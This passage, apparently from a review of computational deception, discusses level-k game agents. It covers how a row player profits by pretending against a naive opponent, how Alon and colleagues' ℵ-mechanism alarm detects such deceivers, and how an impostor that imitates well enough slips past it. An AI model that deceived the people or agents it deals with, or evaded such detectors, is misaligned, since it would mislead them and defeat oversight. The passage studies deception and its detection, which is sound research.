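The level 1 row player loses nothing by pretending against a level 0 opponent, because Left yields 4 in either row. In the simulations, the difference between the two players' payoffs averaged 7 points, close to the maximum of 8 for a round. Against a level 2 opponent, the same trick loses 2 points every round. Without the alarm, the row player dismisses the opponent's surprising moves as random noise and carries on.

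The row player can't see its payoffs, so its alarm relies on how often the opponent chooses each column. Once the alarm goes off, the row player chooses the row with the best worst case, which in game 1 is Top. An honest player would also choose Top, so the alarm restores the honest result. It works better here than in the ultimatum game because the safe response doesn't require the player to hurt itself. However, the alarm here protects the would-be deceiver from an opponent that reasons more deeply still.

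### What the richer models cost

Explicit beliefs make planning much harder. The ultimatum game has 11 possible offers and 2 possible replies in each round, so 12 rounds have about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ possible histories. Against a count-based receiver, the sender would need to distinguish only about 1.4 million tallies. Alon and colleagues' sender plans approximately, using random sampling, and has to simulate how the receiver's beliefs will change. Each further level adds another simulation inside the one before.

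The richer models also need stronger assumptions. Alon and colleagues' receiver knows every possible type of level −1 sender and is unsure only which one it faces. The players also know how random each other's choices are. The receiver attributes every mismatch to a difference in level, but a wrong assumption about the sender's preferences would set off the same alarm. A player at a lower level than the receiver expects would also set it off, even though the receiver could understand that player. The alarm also misses an impostor that imitates well enough.

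Models that aren't based on payoffs also leave things out. According to Sarkadi's survey, logical models of dishonesty gain rigour but can't represent degrees of trust, bias or theory of mind, and models of deceptive reasoning aren't part of a larger system. Sarkadi proposes a framework called DAMAS that would combine these approaches, but it is a plan for future research.

Alon and colleagues acknowledge that even the ℵ-mechanism can't reason about what a deceiver wants or plans, and an unexpectedly generous opponent can set it off too. It detects behaviour that the player's model doesn't cover, whatever the reason. An honest player who abandoned a plan halfway through a game could therefore trigger the same punishment as a deceiver.
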